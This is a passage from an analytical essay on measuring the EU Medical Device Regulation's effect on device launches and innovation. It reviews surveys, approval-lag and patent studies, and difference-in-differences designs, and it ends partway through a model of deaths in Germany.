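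Industry figures are similar. MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), which 138 device makers answered, reports averages of 19.5 months for a quality system and 21.8 months for a product's technical file, with more than half of the time passing before the review starts or after it ends. Azamatov and colleagues noticed that the survey's numbers are inconsistent. For large firms' technical files, the median times are about 6 months before the review, 13.7 months in review and 4 months afterwards. These add up to roughly 24 months, which is more than the reported total, and waiting makes up about 42% of that sum. Medians do not add up exactly, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

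The European Commission attributes the wait almost equally to manufacturers and notified bodies. Of the notified bodies, 71% told the Commission that more than half of the clinical reports they receive are incomplete or inaccurate. Better guidance might have prevented some of these faults, so manufacturers may not be entirely to blame for them.

Measuring a delay in certification requires knowing how long the process took before. The only earlier figure available here comes from a survey by the consultancy BCG and UCLA Biodesign, a university centre for medical innovation. According to PlasticsToday's *Gone Are the Days of Europe-First Medical Device Innovation* (2022), new devices in that survey needed an average of 3.2 months of regulatory review in Europe before the MDR. Subtracting this from 21.8 months would give an unsound estimate of the delay, more than 18 months, because the two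 surveys asked different firms about different devices and may have measured from different starting points.

Most of the waiting concerns products that patients can already get. A catheter, for example, can stay on sale under the transition rules while a notified body reviews its file. Patients forgo benefits only when they wait for new devices. Old devices in the queue have presumably lengthened that wait, so part of the delay should fade once the transition ends in 2028.

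From February 2027, an EU regulation limits the phases of an assessment to 260 days in total and caps the number of interruptions. From 2028, notified bodies must also publish their median time from application to certificate. Azamatov and colleagues welcome this as the first independent measure, but it will start more than six years after the MDR began to apply, and there will be no figure from the Directives to compare it with.

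### Where firms launch first

For decades, device makers usually went to Europe first, because a CE mark was quicker and cheaper to get than FDA approval. MedTech Europe asked firms where they preferred to seek first approval for new devices before the MDR and where they prefer to seek it now. Among large firms, the share choosing the EU fell from 72% to 39%, while the share choosing the US rose from 14% to 44%. Among small and medium-sized firms, the EU share fell from 77% to 58%, but the EU remained the most common choice.

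Those drops of 33 and 19 percentage points amount to about 21 of the 64 large firms and 14 of the 74 smaller ones, if all of them answered the question. The firms gave both answers in spring 2024, so the "before" figure depends on memory, and by then the industry had been complaining about the MDR for years. The survey includes few firms that had stayed away from the MDR, since 93% of respondents had already moved at least some products to it.

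The BCG and UCLA Biodesign survey found the same shift earlier. It covered 104 company leaders and 105 new products, nearly half of which had launched in the EU. Of the companies behind those, 89% said they would put US approval first from then on, and 23% of respondents with a CE mark planned to go to Japan and China before the EU. These were plans, stated less than a year after the MDR began to apply. Every product in the sample had US approval, clearance or a special US designation for promising devices, so the survey excluded firms that sold only in Europe. The survey report also lists Brexit and pressure on prices as reasons for avoiding Europe.

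The US had also become more attractive. BCG's *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU* credits the FDA's investment in keeping up with digital technology, and 79% of respondents agreed that the agency was responding well to advances in the field. This makes it hard to measure European losses from first-launch figures. Suppose a device reaches Europe in 2024 whatever the EU does, and a faster FDA moves its US launch from 2026 to 2023. The device now launches first in the US instead of Europe, but European patients get it no later than before, and the forgone benefit depends only on when they get it.

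Approval records don't depend on people's memory. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024) uses the marketing history that the FDA publishes for each high-risk device. Of 230 devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, 46 had launched first in the US, and the yearly number of these devices rose from two to 12.

The rise fits the surveys, but it is weak evidence about the MDR because it began four years before the EU adopted the regulation. The authors point to American reforms. The data also lag, because devices that launched abroad first took a median of 5.1 years to get FDA approval. Many of those that the FDA approved in 2023 had therefore probably gone on sale abroad around 2018, under the old European rules. If launches in Europe had collapsed in 2021, FDA approvals would hardly have reflected it before 2026.

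Oguri, Fujiu and Takeda (2026), in *Approval Lag for Ablation Catheters*, compared European and US approval dates for each of 26 catheters that doctors use to correct abnormal heart rhythms. European approval came 29.5 months earlier on average. Three of the catheters won European approval after the MDR began to apply. Europe was still first for all three, by 19 months, one month and nine months, an average of about 10 months, compared with 32 for the other 23 devices.

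Europe's lead may well have shrunk, but the study's inclusion rule exaggerates the change. A catheter counted only if the EU, the US and Japan had all approved it, so one that Europe approved in 2023 and the US approves in 2028 would not be in the data yet. The rule also excludes any catheter that reached American patients but never European ones.

### Launches that firms cancelled

Asking firms about cancelled launches comes closest to measuring products that never reached the market. The main evidence comes from *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, which found that six of 26 digital health firms had cancelled a planned launch. The survey was emailed to 691 firms and received 35 replies. Even if the 26 firms had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 42%.

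Firms with a grievance may again have been more willing to reply, but the sample is also biased in the opposite direction. The email addresses came from EUDAMED, so every firm contacted had already registered a software product there. The survey therefore missed any start-up that looked at the likely costs and gave up before registering anything, though its product would be the clearest example of one that never launched.

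A "yes" is also very weak evidence about the loss. The survey did not ask what the cancelled products were for, and firms drop plans for many reasons in any year. Nobody has a comparable cancellation rate from the years of the Directives. Some cancelled devices may have reached users in another form. Sixteen of the 35 firms thought certification was not worthwhile for products sold to individual consumers. Such a firm can remove the medical claims from its app and sell it as a wellness product. Its customers lose the outside checks and perhaps the most useful functions, but they still get some of the benefit.

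The German-language survey by BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH gives a higher figure, 40%, but describes it in two ways. According to the summary, these manufacturers "have not launched innovative products in the EU", which could mean that each held back a single product. According to the detailed results, they "no longer place innovations on the market" there, which sounds like they stopped completely. Over half of them launched in other markets instead, most often the US. That leaves fewer than a fifth of all respondents who may not have launched their innovations anywhere.

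Another approach is to count the new products that do get through. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's latest survey, 86 manufacturers had 49,671 devices on MDR certificates. Of these, 3,121 (6%) were new, which the institute defines as never having carried a CE mark and needing one under the MDR. Sixteen were novel, meaning there was little or no experience with anything similar, and four were breakthrough devices, which must also promise a large benefit for patients with a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition.

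The low count of novel devices, 16 out of nearly 50,000, has no baseline because nobody counted them in the same way under the Directives. Firms facing a deadline also had good reason to move their old products first. The figure of 3,121 may be too high, because elsewhere in the survey the institute's examples of new devices include those that the MDR moved into a higher risk class, which would normally have had a CE mark already. All these figures count catalogue numbers, so the 16 novel devices could in principle be 16 sizes of one implant. The count will be more useful if somebody repeats it in a few years, when old products no longer make up so much of what is certified.

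### Patents, trials and investment

Effects on research should appear years before effects on launches. In the MedTech Europe survey, 48% of large device makers and 54% of smaller ones reported fewer projects to develop new devices since the MDR, while 19% of large makers and 13% of smaller ones reported more. In a survey by BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, 53% of responding manufacturers said they had cut research projects over five years because of the two regulations, and nearly half of those had cut them by more than three-quarters.

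However, more firms in MedTech Europe's survey had raised their research budgets than had cut them (39% against 18% among large device makers, and 41% against 33% among smaller firms). The extra money may be going into studies that existing products need for their new certificates, or into fewer, more expensive projects. MedTech Europe says it is uncertain whether the spending will produce new devices.

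The industry looks healthy in aggregate. The European Commission reports that medical device patents granted rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024, and patent applications by 19%. Applications to run clinical investigations (studies of a device in patients) held steady, and authorities continued to approve about 85% of them. Sales also kept growing. The Commission concludes that research continues, but adds that evidence of this on the market "is not yet apparent".

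Patents are a weak guide to European launches because inventors file for a world market. A German firm that now plans to launch in the United States still has reason to patent its invention in Europe, if only to keep competitors out. The industry groups put the time from first idea to market at five to eight years, which means many inventions from 2024 have yet to reach a notified body. The MDR may also have reduced patent applications even though the total rose. If applications would have risen by 32% without it, the actual rise of 19% means about one in ten was lost.

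The steady number of clinical investigations is also consistent with a decline in new devices, because the MDR requires more clinical evidence per device. If one new device in four needed a study under the Directives and one in two needs one now, a constant number of studies means half as many new devices. These proportions are illustrative, and nobody has published the real ones. Some of the studies also concern old devices.

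The Commission accepts that sales growth probably reflects rising demand more than innovation. Azamatov and colleagues found that the most heavily regulated parts of the market grow slowest, with forecasts of 4–8% a year for implants compared with 15–20% for digital health and wearables. They warn against blaming regulation for the difference, since the implant business is also older and larger.

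Venture capital should react fastest, because investors consider the cost of approval long before a launch. According to RAPS, EY's study for the Commission found that the regulations had dampened investment in devices. But interest rates and the pandemic-era investment boom and slump also affected funding, and isolating the MDR's effect would require a comparison with similar start-ups not subject to it.

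Patents last 20 years from filing, so each month in certification is a month less of protected sales. The EU extends protection to compensate for this delay for medicines, but not for devices. According to Azamatov and colleagues, Peters (2026) modelled the incentive to develop devices and calculated that a three-year extension for class III devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%, or total effort by 5.6% in a version of the model that includes the US market. The extension is hypothetical, and nobody has checked the model against what firms actually spend.

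The surveys and the totals can all be correct. European firms could be patenting more, running as many trials and selling more, while launching some products late and others only in America. The surveys identify firms that blame the MDR but don't measure the number or value of the products involved. The totals cover the whole industry but don't show how much higher they would have been without the MDR. More surveys or totals of the same kind would not provide this missing information.

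### Following US devices into Europe

The strongest available test starts with products known to exist. The FDA publishes a list of the devices it approves, with dates. A researcher could record whether and when each one reached the EU, then compare devices the FDA approved before the MDR began to apply with those it approved afterwards. The researcher could identify each product missing from Europe by name and maker and, for high-risk devices, consult a published file on its benefits and risks.

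Both groups would need the same length of follow-up. Suppose that, of 100 devices from before the MDR, 80 reached the EU within two years of US approval and 85 within four. Of 100 devices from afterwards, 65 arrived within two years and 80 within four. Fifteen devices would seem to be lost after two years, but the gap would shrink to five after four years because the other ten were only delayed. As of December 2026, only devices that the FDA approved by the end of 2022 have four years of follow-up.

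High-risk devices have the best records but suit this test badly. In Kadakia and colleagues' sample, 184 of 230 had launched abroad before the FDA approved them. Many such devices got their CE marks under the Directives, so their presence in Europe is not evidence of the MDR's effect. The test needs devices that Europe did not yet have, and the sample has only 46 US-first devices over 11 years. If half of those came before the MDR and half after, the share reaching Europe would have to change by nearly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual level.

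Lower-risk devices would work better because they are far more numerous and, before the MDR, reached the US and Europe at about the same time. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study of 12 companies in which high-risk devices reached the US about three years after Europe. For devices that took the FDA's simpler route, for products similar to existing ones, the average gap was about four months, and by 2010 it was only 18 days. The review calls the study's methods obscure and open to industry bias, so these numbers are rough. If they are about right, a lower-risk device that the FDA cleared in 2022 would normally have reached Europe within months, and its absence would be some evidence of the MDR's effect.

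The FDA clears thousands of such devices a year, many of them small modifications, so a researcher would have to draw a random sample and check it by hand. Manufacturers sell the same device under different names or in slightly different versions. European dates are scattered, so Oguri and colleagues had to combine certificates, manufacturers' declarations and company announcements. EUDAMED now makes recent arrivals easier to verify, but not those from before the MDR. Firms may also have hurried to get certificates under the Directives before May 2021, which would make the year or two before then a poor baseline.

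Nobody appears to have published such a study. Kadakia and colleagues came closest, but they looked backwards from US approval and did not check whether the 46 US-first devices later reached Europe. Oguri and colleagues had dates for both markets but included only devices that had succeeded in both. Tracing the 46 devices through European records would be an easy first step, although that alone could not isolate the MDR's effect.

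Even a complete study would miss devices that no firm developed for any market. It would also miss devices that small European firms used to launch only at home, since these never appear on the FDA's list. If the MDR now pushes some of these firms to seek US approval first, the list will gain devices it would not have contained before, and the two groups will no longer be quite alike.

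## Separating the rule's effect from everything else

The pandemic, Brexit or ordinary product turnover could account for some of the devices missing from Europe, so even a complete list of them would not show how many the MDR removed. To estimate what would have happened without a rule, economists usually look at a group of products or countries that it did not affect.

### How difference-in-differences works

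Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a country starts to require clinical trials for hearing aids but changes nothing for spectacle lenses. Hearing aid launches fall by 15, from 50 in the year before the rule to 35 in the year after, while lens launches fall by eight, from 80 to 72. Something other than the rule, perhaps a recession, must have caused the fall in lens launches. If the same cause also reduced hearing aid launches by eight, the rule accounts for the other seven.

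The general formula is:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (unaffected group after − unaffected group before)

Subtracting each group's "before" figure from its "after" figure removes lasting differences between the groups, such as firms launching more lenses than hearing aids every year. Subtracting one group's change from the other's then removes the effects of events that affected both equally.

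The key assumption, which economists call parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can check this directly. If launches of hearing aids were going to fall by 12 anyway, the rule prevented three launches, not seven. Researchers usually look at earlier years. If launches of both products rose and fell together for a decade, they would more plausibly have continued to do so without the rule. But this test can miss a slow divergence when the numbers are small, and it cannot rule out a new event that affects only one group in the year the rule starts.

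The method also fails if firms react before the "before" measurement, or if the rule changes the comparison group. If three firms respond to the trial requirement by launching lenses instead of hearing aids, lens launches fall by five rather than eight. The estimate then rises from seven lost hearing aids to ten, although the rule's effect on hearing aids is unchanged.

For many products over many years, researchers do the same subtraction with a regression. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used this one, shown here without its subscripts, to study American device rules:

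outcome = type effect + year effect + β × reclassified + error

The type effect is the usual level of the outcome, such as the number of patents, for one type of device. The year effect is the change in the outcome that all types shared in that year. "Reclassified" equals one for a type after the FDA moved it to another risk class, and zero otherwise. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences estimate.

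The FDA moved different device types in different years, so a type that it moved early could serve as a comparison for one that it moved later. This would distort β if firms were still adjusting to the earlier move. Rogers avoided this by building a separate dataset for each move, with its own comparison types.

### Comparing device types within one country

The FDA's reclassifications are useful because the agency changes the rules for one type of device while leaving similar types alone. Rogers studied 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from class III to class II on its own initiative. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, while the maker of a class II device usually only has to show that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Rogers also studied simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from class II to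 class I, where a firm generally only has to register its facility. In an industry survey that Rogers cites, firms reported average FDA-related costs of $75 million for a class III device and $24 million for a class II device.

Rogers compared reclassified device types with three groups: types that the FDA reclassified later, types that treat similar conditions, and types with similar numbers of patents and new firms over the previous five years. In the decade before a change, patents and device submissions followed similar trends for the reclassified types and the types matched on patents and new firms.

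After a device type moved from class III to class II, firms filed about 12 more patents a year for it, on top of a starting level of eight, and submitted three more new devices a year, on top of a starting level of one. The number of firms making their first ever submission rose by 600%, from one every 14 years to about one every two years for each type. Rogers notes that firms could bring over devices that Europe had already approved, so part of the American gain was access to products that European patients already had.

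The effects of moving from class II to class I were smaller. Patents rose by about 60%, but in Rogers's preferred comparison the increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and this estimate is firmer. Rogers reports that prices of the related outpatient procedures fell by 32%, but converting the regression's logarithms to percentages gives about 27%. This result rests on 15 types of device and only two years of prices from before the change, too short a period to show whether prices were already diverging. When human experts, instead of a language model, matched devices to procedures, the fall was less than half as large.

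The safety results are less reassuring than the paper's abstract, which reports no increase in severe adverse events. After device types moved from class III to class II, hospitalisation reports rose by about three a year per type relative to types with similar records, from a starting level of one every four years. The increase is statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison but not in the other two. More devices in use would also produce more reports even if each device were as safe as before. Rogers could not adjust for this because the insurance data covered procedures for only three of the 12 types.

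After device types moved from class II to class I, reports of hospitalisation fell by 1.8 a year relative to similar types. The deregulated types had started at only 0.14 reports a year, so most of the gap arose because reports about the comparison types went up. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that reports about the deregulated types would have gone up by as much without the move. Rogers did find a similar pattern for the 15 types with insurance data after dividing reports by the number of procedures.

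Rogers attributes the apparent improvement in safety to lawsuits. In the 1990s a maker of class II devices could often cite its compliance with FDA rules as a defence in court, but it lost that defence when its device moved to class I. Safety improved most at large firms, which have more to lose in court. A 2015 deregulation that left makers' legal exposure unchanged brought no improvement. Europe has fewer class actions and smaller damages, so lighter rules there might not have the same effect on safety.

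The FDA also chose to move only types it considered safe enough, so the results may not hold for others. Rogers excluded types whose makers had petitioned for the change. Patents for those types rose more than twice as much in the long run. Firms probably ask for lighter rules where they already see a market, so including those types would count growth that was coming anyway as an effect of the change.

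The estimates in Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* have changed between drafts. Earlier slides reported a tenfold rise in firm entry and a 25% fall in prices, and put the forgone benefits of regulating about 2,500 class II types at $132 billion a year. A Cato Institute brief based on a February 2023 draft put them at up to $55 billion. The 2025 version gives about $53 million a year for each reclassified type. Multiplying that by 2,500 gives $132 billion again, but this total assumes that the types the FDA left alone would respond like the ones it reclassified.

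The MDR tightened the rules on devices, and the effect of tightening a rule may not be the reverse of the effect of loosening it. A firm that already sells a device has paid to develop it and may keep it on the market despite higher costs, even if the same costs would have stopped it from developing the device in the first place.

Another comparison within the American system shows how much delay comes from unclear requirements. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared the first high-risk device of its kind to seek FDA approval with later ones. The first devices spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in approval, which implies about 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimated that this delay cost more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less often the first to seek approval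 for a new kind of device.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, which suggests that regulators' need to understand it explains little of the delay. Times fell noticeably once the FDA published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a paper on medical software, explains that Stern separates uncertainty about how a product works from uncertainty about what an application must contain. If the same pattern holds in Europe, clearer instructions could remove part of the MDR's delay without lowering the standard of proof. The finding has limits, since pioneers may differ from followers in ways that also slow approval, and a study of approval times doesn't cover devices whose makers never applied.

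### Comparing countries

Before the MDR, Europe and the United States applied different standards to the same high-risk devices, so researchers could compare the two, which the MDR has since prevented. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to study coronary stents, which hold open the heart's arteries. Their data cover monthly purchases from 2004 to 2013 by 372 hospitals in the United States and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK.

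In an average month, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier on average. About 81% of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States, although these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. But the American rules produced better evidence. Manufacturers had published a clinical trial before launch for 86% of the stents sold in the United States and 20% of those sold in Europe. A typical American stent had been tested on about 1,300 trial patients, compared with 280 for a European stent that had a published trial.

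The FDA does not account for the whole gap between 39 and 11. Grennan and Town also found more products in Europe among balloons for widening arteries, which faced similar rules in both markets. They suggest that only some manufacturers already had sales networks in the United States.

To find out whether the extra evidence was worth having, Grennan and Town compared stents sold in Europe that were in trials for the American market with others that were not. Over their first two years on sale, use of the stents in trials grew about 2.7-fold relative to patients who were examined but received no stent, while use of the others grew about 1.5-fold. Differences in use between stents also narrowed more among those in trials, where the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.89 to 0.39, than among the rest, where it fell from 0.99 to 0.84. Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors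 learned from the American trials which stents worked, and learned almost nothing from ordinary use.

That conclusion depends on an assumption similar to parallel trends. If manufacturers had put only the most uncertain stents through American trials, there would have been more to learn about those stents than about the others. The starting spreads are similar, 0.89 and 0.99, which suggests that manufacturers chose stents for their expected profits rather than their uncertainty.

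Grennan and Town then modeled the market to find how much testing would bring buyers and manufacturers the greatest combined gain. For stents, the American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy, while Europe would have gained 5–8% by requiring trials at least six months longer. If doctors could learn as much from patients after launch as from trials, and at no extra cost, the gain would be 19%.

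This is direct evidence that patients are better off without some of the devices a stricter rule keeps out. But it covers only stents, which are a favourable case because the market is large and has many substitutes, so losing one product matters little and sales can cover the cost of a big trial. Neither is true of a catheter that surgeons use on a few hundred newborns a year. The model also includes only products that somebody had already developed, so it leaves out any that were never developed because of the cost of trials.

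### Rules that cover every firm at once

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it is based. Like the MDR, it left no obvious group of unaffected products.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Most apps have few users, so losing a third of them reduces app use by much less than a third. The fall in new apps may matter more, because developers cannot tell in advance which app will succeed.

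The main evidence that the GDPR caused these changes is their timing. Google runs the store worldwide, and even a Brazilian developer with users in Spain has to comply with the GDPR, so there is no group of apps that was clearly unaffected to use as a comparison. Google also raised its technical requirements for new apps in 2018, which could account for part of the drop. The study's big advantage is that Google's store gives every app a public page, so the researchers could count apps as they appeared and disappeared, which nobody could do for medical devices in Europe.

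Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about EU rules in general in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to examine the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. EU patenting did not fall after any of them, and they argue that this alone rules out the strongest claims that regulation kills innovation.

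But a rising total can hide a loss, as with medical device patents. Patent applications for privacy technology from the EU rose by 23% between 2015–17 and 2019–22, while those from the United States rose by 47%. If the EU would otherwise have matched the American growth rate, its applications were about 17% lower than they would have been.

The paper then looks only at patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which it treats as a sign of quality. These patents grew by 71% in the EU and 44% in the US. The paper interprets this as evidence that the GDPR discouraged low-value patents but not valuable ones. That may be right, but the filter selects for international collaboration as much as for quality.

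Tomić and Dragičević call the GDPR their cleanest test because the EU did not pair it with subsidies, as it did with the Green Deal. But when they tested whether the future law predicted earlier patents, which it should not, the results raised doubts about parallel trends. The United States is also a poor comparison because its technology companies have to comply with the GDPR when they serve European users. If the law discouraged privacy inventions in both places, the gap between them would miss most of the effect.

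The study also used synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences that compares the EU with a weighted mix of other countries. The mix that best matched the EU's privacy patents before 2018 was 70% United States and 30% Japan. Afterwards, privacy technology's share of patents was 4.6 percentage points lower in the EU than in the mix. To judge whether this was chance, the study repeated the analysis for each of the 11 other countries as if that country had introduced the law. The EU's result ranked third out of 12, which gives a p-value of 0.25. With only 12 results to rank, the lowest possible p-value was one in 12, or 0.083, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the effect was.

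Another part of the paper attributes only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, with a margin of error that includes zero. It measures regulation by a general OECD index of rules that restrict competition, which can hardly reflect changes in medical or data rules. The result for the AI Act compares 2016–20 with 2021 alone, three years before the Act became law. The paper is useful evidence against the claim that rules explain most of Europe's technology gap, but it does not show that these rules had no harmful effects.

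### Why the MDR is hard to isolate

The MDR's effect is hard to isolate mainly because the EU changed the rules for every medical device on the same day. This is as if the new rule in the earlier example had covered both hearing aids and lenses. Some types of device were affected more than others, but none stayed under the old rules alone. Azamatov and colleagues met this problem when they asked whether the MDR had driven mergers among device makers. They found that stricter rules and mergers had increased together, but no study had separated the regulation's contribution from other causes.

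The date when the MDR began to affect launches is also unclear, because companies could start planning for it as soon as the EU adopted it in 2017. Suppose firms would have launched 100 devices a year without the MDR, but launched 90 in 2019 because they were already cutting back, and 80 in 2022. Comparing 2019 with 2022 gives a loss of 10 when the true loss is 20. If firms rushed through 115 launches under the Directives in 2020, comparing that year with 2022 overstates the loss as 35.

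There is some evidence that companies react this early. Tomić and Dragičević found that patents followed the build-up of EU policy documents over the years more closely than the date the GDPR began to apply. Rogers allowed for early reactions by dating the effect on patents from the FDA's announcement, but dated the effect on device submissions from the day the change took effect, since no firm could submit under the new rules before then. The equivalent dates for the MDR would be 2017 and 2021.

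Even 2021 is only the start, because the transition for legacy devices runs to 2027 or 2028. In a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 152 device makers reported that by October 2025 they had 2,736 old certificates kept in force by the extended transition and 772 certificates under the MDR. Any "after" period that ends before 2028 mixes devices that have borne the full cost with devices that have not.

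The pandemic and Brexit overlapped with the start of the MDR, and they need different corrections. The pandemic disrupted hospitals and supply chains in both Europe and the United States, so comparing the two can remove at least the disruption they shared. Brexit affected almost only Europe. British notified bodies lost the right to certify devices for the EU at the end of 2020, five months before the MDR applied, and their clients had to find new ones. Comparing Europe with the United States would wrongly attribute the resulting delays to the MDR.

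The United States is a doubtful comparison because the MDR has led companies to move launches there. The chief medical officer of Integra LifeSciences, an American manufacturer, told a London conference that the company would launch no new product in the EU before the United States because of the MDR's requirements, according to BioWorld. If ten devices launch in the United States instead of Europe, the European count falls by ten and the American count rises by ten. Difference-in-differences would then overstate Europe's loss as 20 devices instead of ten. Comparing Europe with countries that accept European certificates, such as Australia, may hide part of the loss, because a device that loses its certificate in Europe may disappear from those countries too.

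### A comparison that could work

The MDR moved some types of device into higher risk classes and left others where they were, so comparing the two groups can help separate the effect of up-classification from other changes. Surgical meshes moved to class III, for example, and much medical software that makers used to certify themselves now needs approval from a notified body. The pandemic, Brexit and the general tightening of the rules affected both groups, but only one was also up-classified.

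In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey, 20,747 of the 134,018 old devices, about 15%, were due for up-classification and would need a notified body for the first time. The survey counted catalogue numbers, and 96 of the 152 firms reported no such devices, so a few firms with long catalogues could account for most of the total. The figure also seems to leave out device types that already needed a notified body and moved to a higher class, as meshes did.

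Comparing the two groups in Europe alone could mislead, because demand for software or mesh might have been changing for reasons unrelated to the rules. Counting launches of the same device types in the United States helps to address this problem. The invented numbers below are yearly launches before and after the MDR.

| Market and type of device | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, up-classified types | 100 | 70 | −30 |
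| EU, unchanged types | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| US, types that the EU up-classified | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| US, types that the EU left unchanged | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the EU, annual launches of up-classified types fell by 15 more than launches of unchanged types. In the United States, where the MDR does not apply, the same gap was five. This suggests five of the 15 launches would have been lost without the reclassification, perhaps because the technology was maturing. The estimated effect of the reclassification is therefore ten fewer launches a year.

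The design now assumes only that, without the MDR, the gap between up-classified and unchanged device types would have changed in Europe as it did in the United States. The two groups no longer need to have moved in parallel. Researchers could test this assumption by pretending that the EU had introduced the MDR in, say, 2013 and running the same calculation on the years around that date. If the assumption holds, the estimated effect should be close to zero.

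The −10 reflects only the extra burden of up-classification. Launches of unchanged types also fell by 15 in the EU and not at all in the United States. Some of that fall may come from the MDR's stricter evidence requirements, which apply to all devices, and some from Brexit or other European events. The design cannot separate these causes. With these numbers, the MDR's full effect on up-classified types would be between 10 lost launches, if the MDR caused none of that 15-launch fall, and 25, if it caused all of it.

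The unexplained part matters far more for the market as a whole. If up-classified types account for 15% of launches, the same as their share of old catalogue numbers, then up-classification reduced launches by 1.5 in every 100, while the common burden could have reduced them by anywhere from 0 to 15 in every 100.

A researcher would first sort the FDA's device types into those that the MDR moved to a higher risk class and those that it did not, preferably before seeing any launch figures. The researcher would have to drop some types because the FDA itself moved a group from class II to class I in late 2019. Firms generally make no submission for class I devices, so their launches would not appear in the American records. The years before 2017 would be the "before" period and the years from 2022 the "after" period, which would leave out both the early withdrawals and the rush to certify. For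 Europe, hospital purchasing records like those that Grennan and Town used would show when doctors first bought each product in both periods. The EU's own database cannot show this for the earlier period.

Two kinds of spillover could bias the result. All devices wait for the same notified bodies, so thousands of newly up-classified products may also have slowed down the unchanged ones. That would reduce launches of the unchanged types too, making the estimated effect too small. Diversion to the United States would make it too large. If the MDR led firms to launch four up-classified devices a year in the United States instead of Europe, the American figure would have been 91 without the MDR, not 95. The decline unrelated to the MDR would then be nine, and the estimate would shrink from −10 to −6. Researchers could check for diversion by seeing whether the firms that stopped launching such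 devices in Europe began launching more of them in the United States.

Distinguishing the effect from chance also takes many launches. If the eight counts in the table vary from year to year as random events do, the margin of error on the −10 is about 54 either way, so the true effect could be a large loss or a gain. A loss of the same proportion would be statistically significant only with about 3,000 launches in each group, 30 times as many as in the table. Launches of the same type of device also tend to rise and fall together, which would raise that number. The FDA clears thousands of lower-risk devices a year, so several years of data might be enough for the unchanged types, but the smaller up-classified group would take much longer to reach that number.

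## Putting a value on missing products

Even a reliable count of the launches that the MDR prevented would not show how much patients lost. The loss from a missing product depends on how many people would have used it, how much it would have helped each of them, and how well the alternatives work:

forgone benefit = users × benefit per user × (1 − substitution rate)

The substitution rate is the share of the product's benefit that users still get from alternatives. If a device that prevents 100 deaths a year disappears, 10 more people die each year if alternatives provide 90% of its benefit, and 100 more die if there is no alternative.

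The number of users alone is a poor guide to a product's benefit. Gandjour estimates that home blood-pressure monitors prevent 2,625 deaths a year among 8.75 million German users. He estimates that external defibrillators, which can restore a heartbeat after a cardiac arrest, prevent 1,658 deaths a year among about 25,000 people whom bystanders and ambulance crews try to revive. Defibrillators thus prevent nearly two-thirds as many deaths with one 350th of the users. The benefit per user can also be hard to estimate. Gandjour counts no deaths avoided from the nearly 27 million CT and MRI scans Germans have each year, because there is little direct evidence that most scans save lives.

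### A model of deaths in Germany

Gandjour's July 2026 model compares the deaths the MDR might prevent by making devices safer with the deaths it might cause by keeping devices from patients. It counts only deaths, so it leaves out the loss of a hearing implant.

The calculation starts with the number of deaths that devices prevent each year. Life expectancy in Germany rose by about two years over two decades, and Gandjour credits health care with one of them. A one-year gain corresponds to death rates falling by about 9.5% at every age, or about 97,000 of Germany's 1.02 million deaths a year. In an American survey, physicians attributed 25% of the progress against eight groups of diseases to surgery and devices, which gives roughly 25,000 deaths avoided. A second American study implies a share of 6.5% of the full two-year gain, or about 13,000 deaths. The model uses the midpoint, 19,000.

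As a check, Gandjour added up the deaths avoided by 14 types of device and got about 16,500. Several of the figures for individual devices are rough judgements. Survival after attempted resuscitation rose from about 10% to 30% in two decades, and Gandjour attributed a third of the rise to defibrillators. For blood-pressure monitors, Gandjour estimated the deaths avoided from a small average fall in blood pressure.

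The 19,000 is the gain from about 20 years of progress, not the total value of having devices. For dialysis, Gandjour compared a newer, more intensive form with ordinary dialysis and estimated that it avoids 1,745 deaths a year. If every dialysis machine disappeared, most of Germany's 87,000 dialysis patients would die. A device that hospitals already used 20 years ago therefore has little or no value in the model, however hard it is to replace. Some of the devices that Osypka withdrew are that old. On the other hand, the estimate from life expectancy attributes progress to devices that is partly due to surgeons.

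The next step estimates how much of the benefit disappears when firms withdraw devices. Gandjour treats niche devices separately because firms are more likely to drop them and hospitals are less able to replace them:

extra deaths = deaths avoided × share of devices withdrawn × (niche part + other part)

niche part = niche share of benefit × niche share of withdrawals × (1 − niche substitution rate)

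other part = other share of benefit × other share of withdrawals × (1 − other substitution rate)

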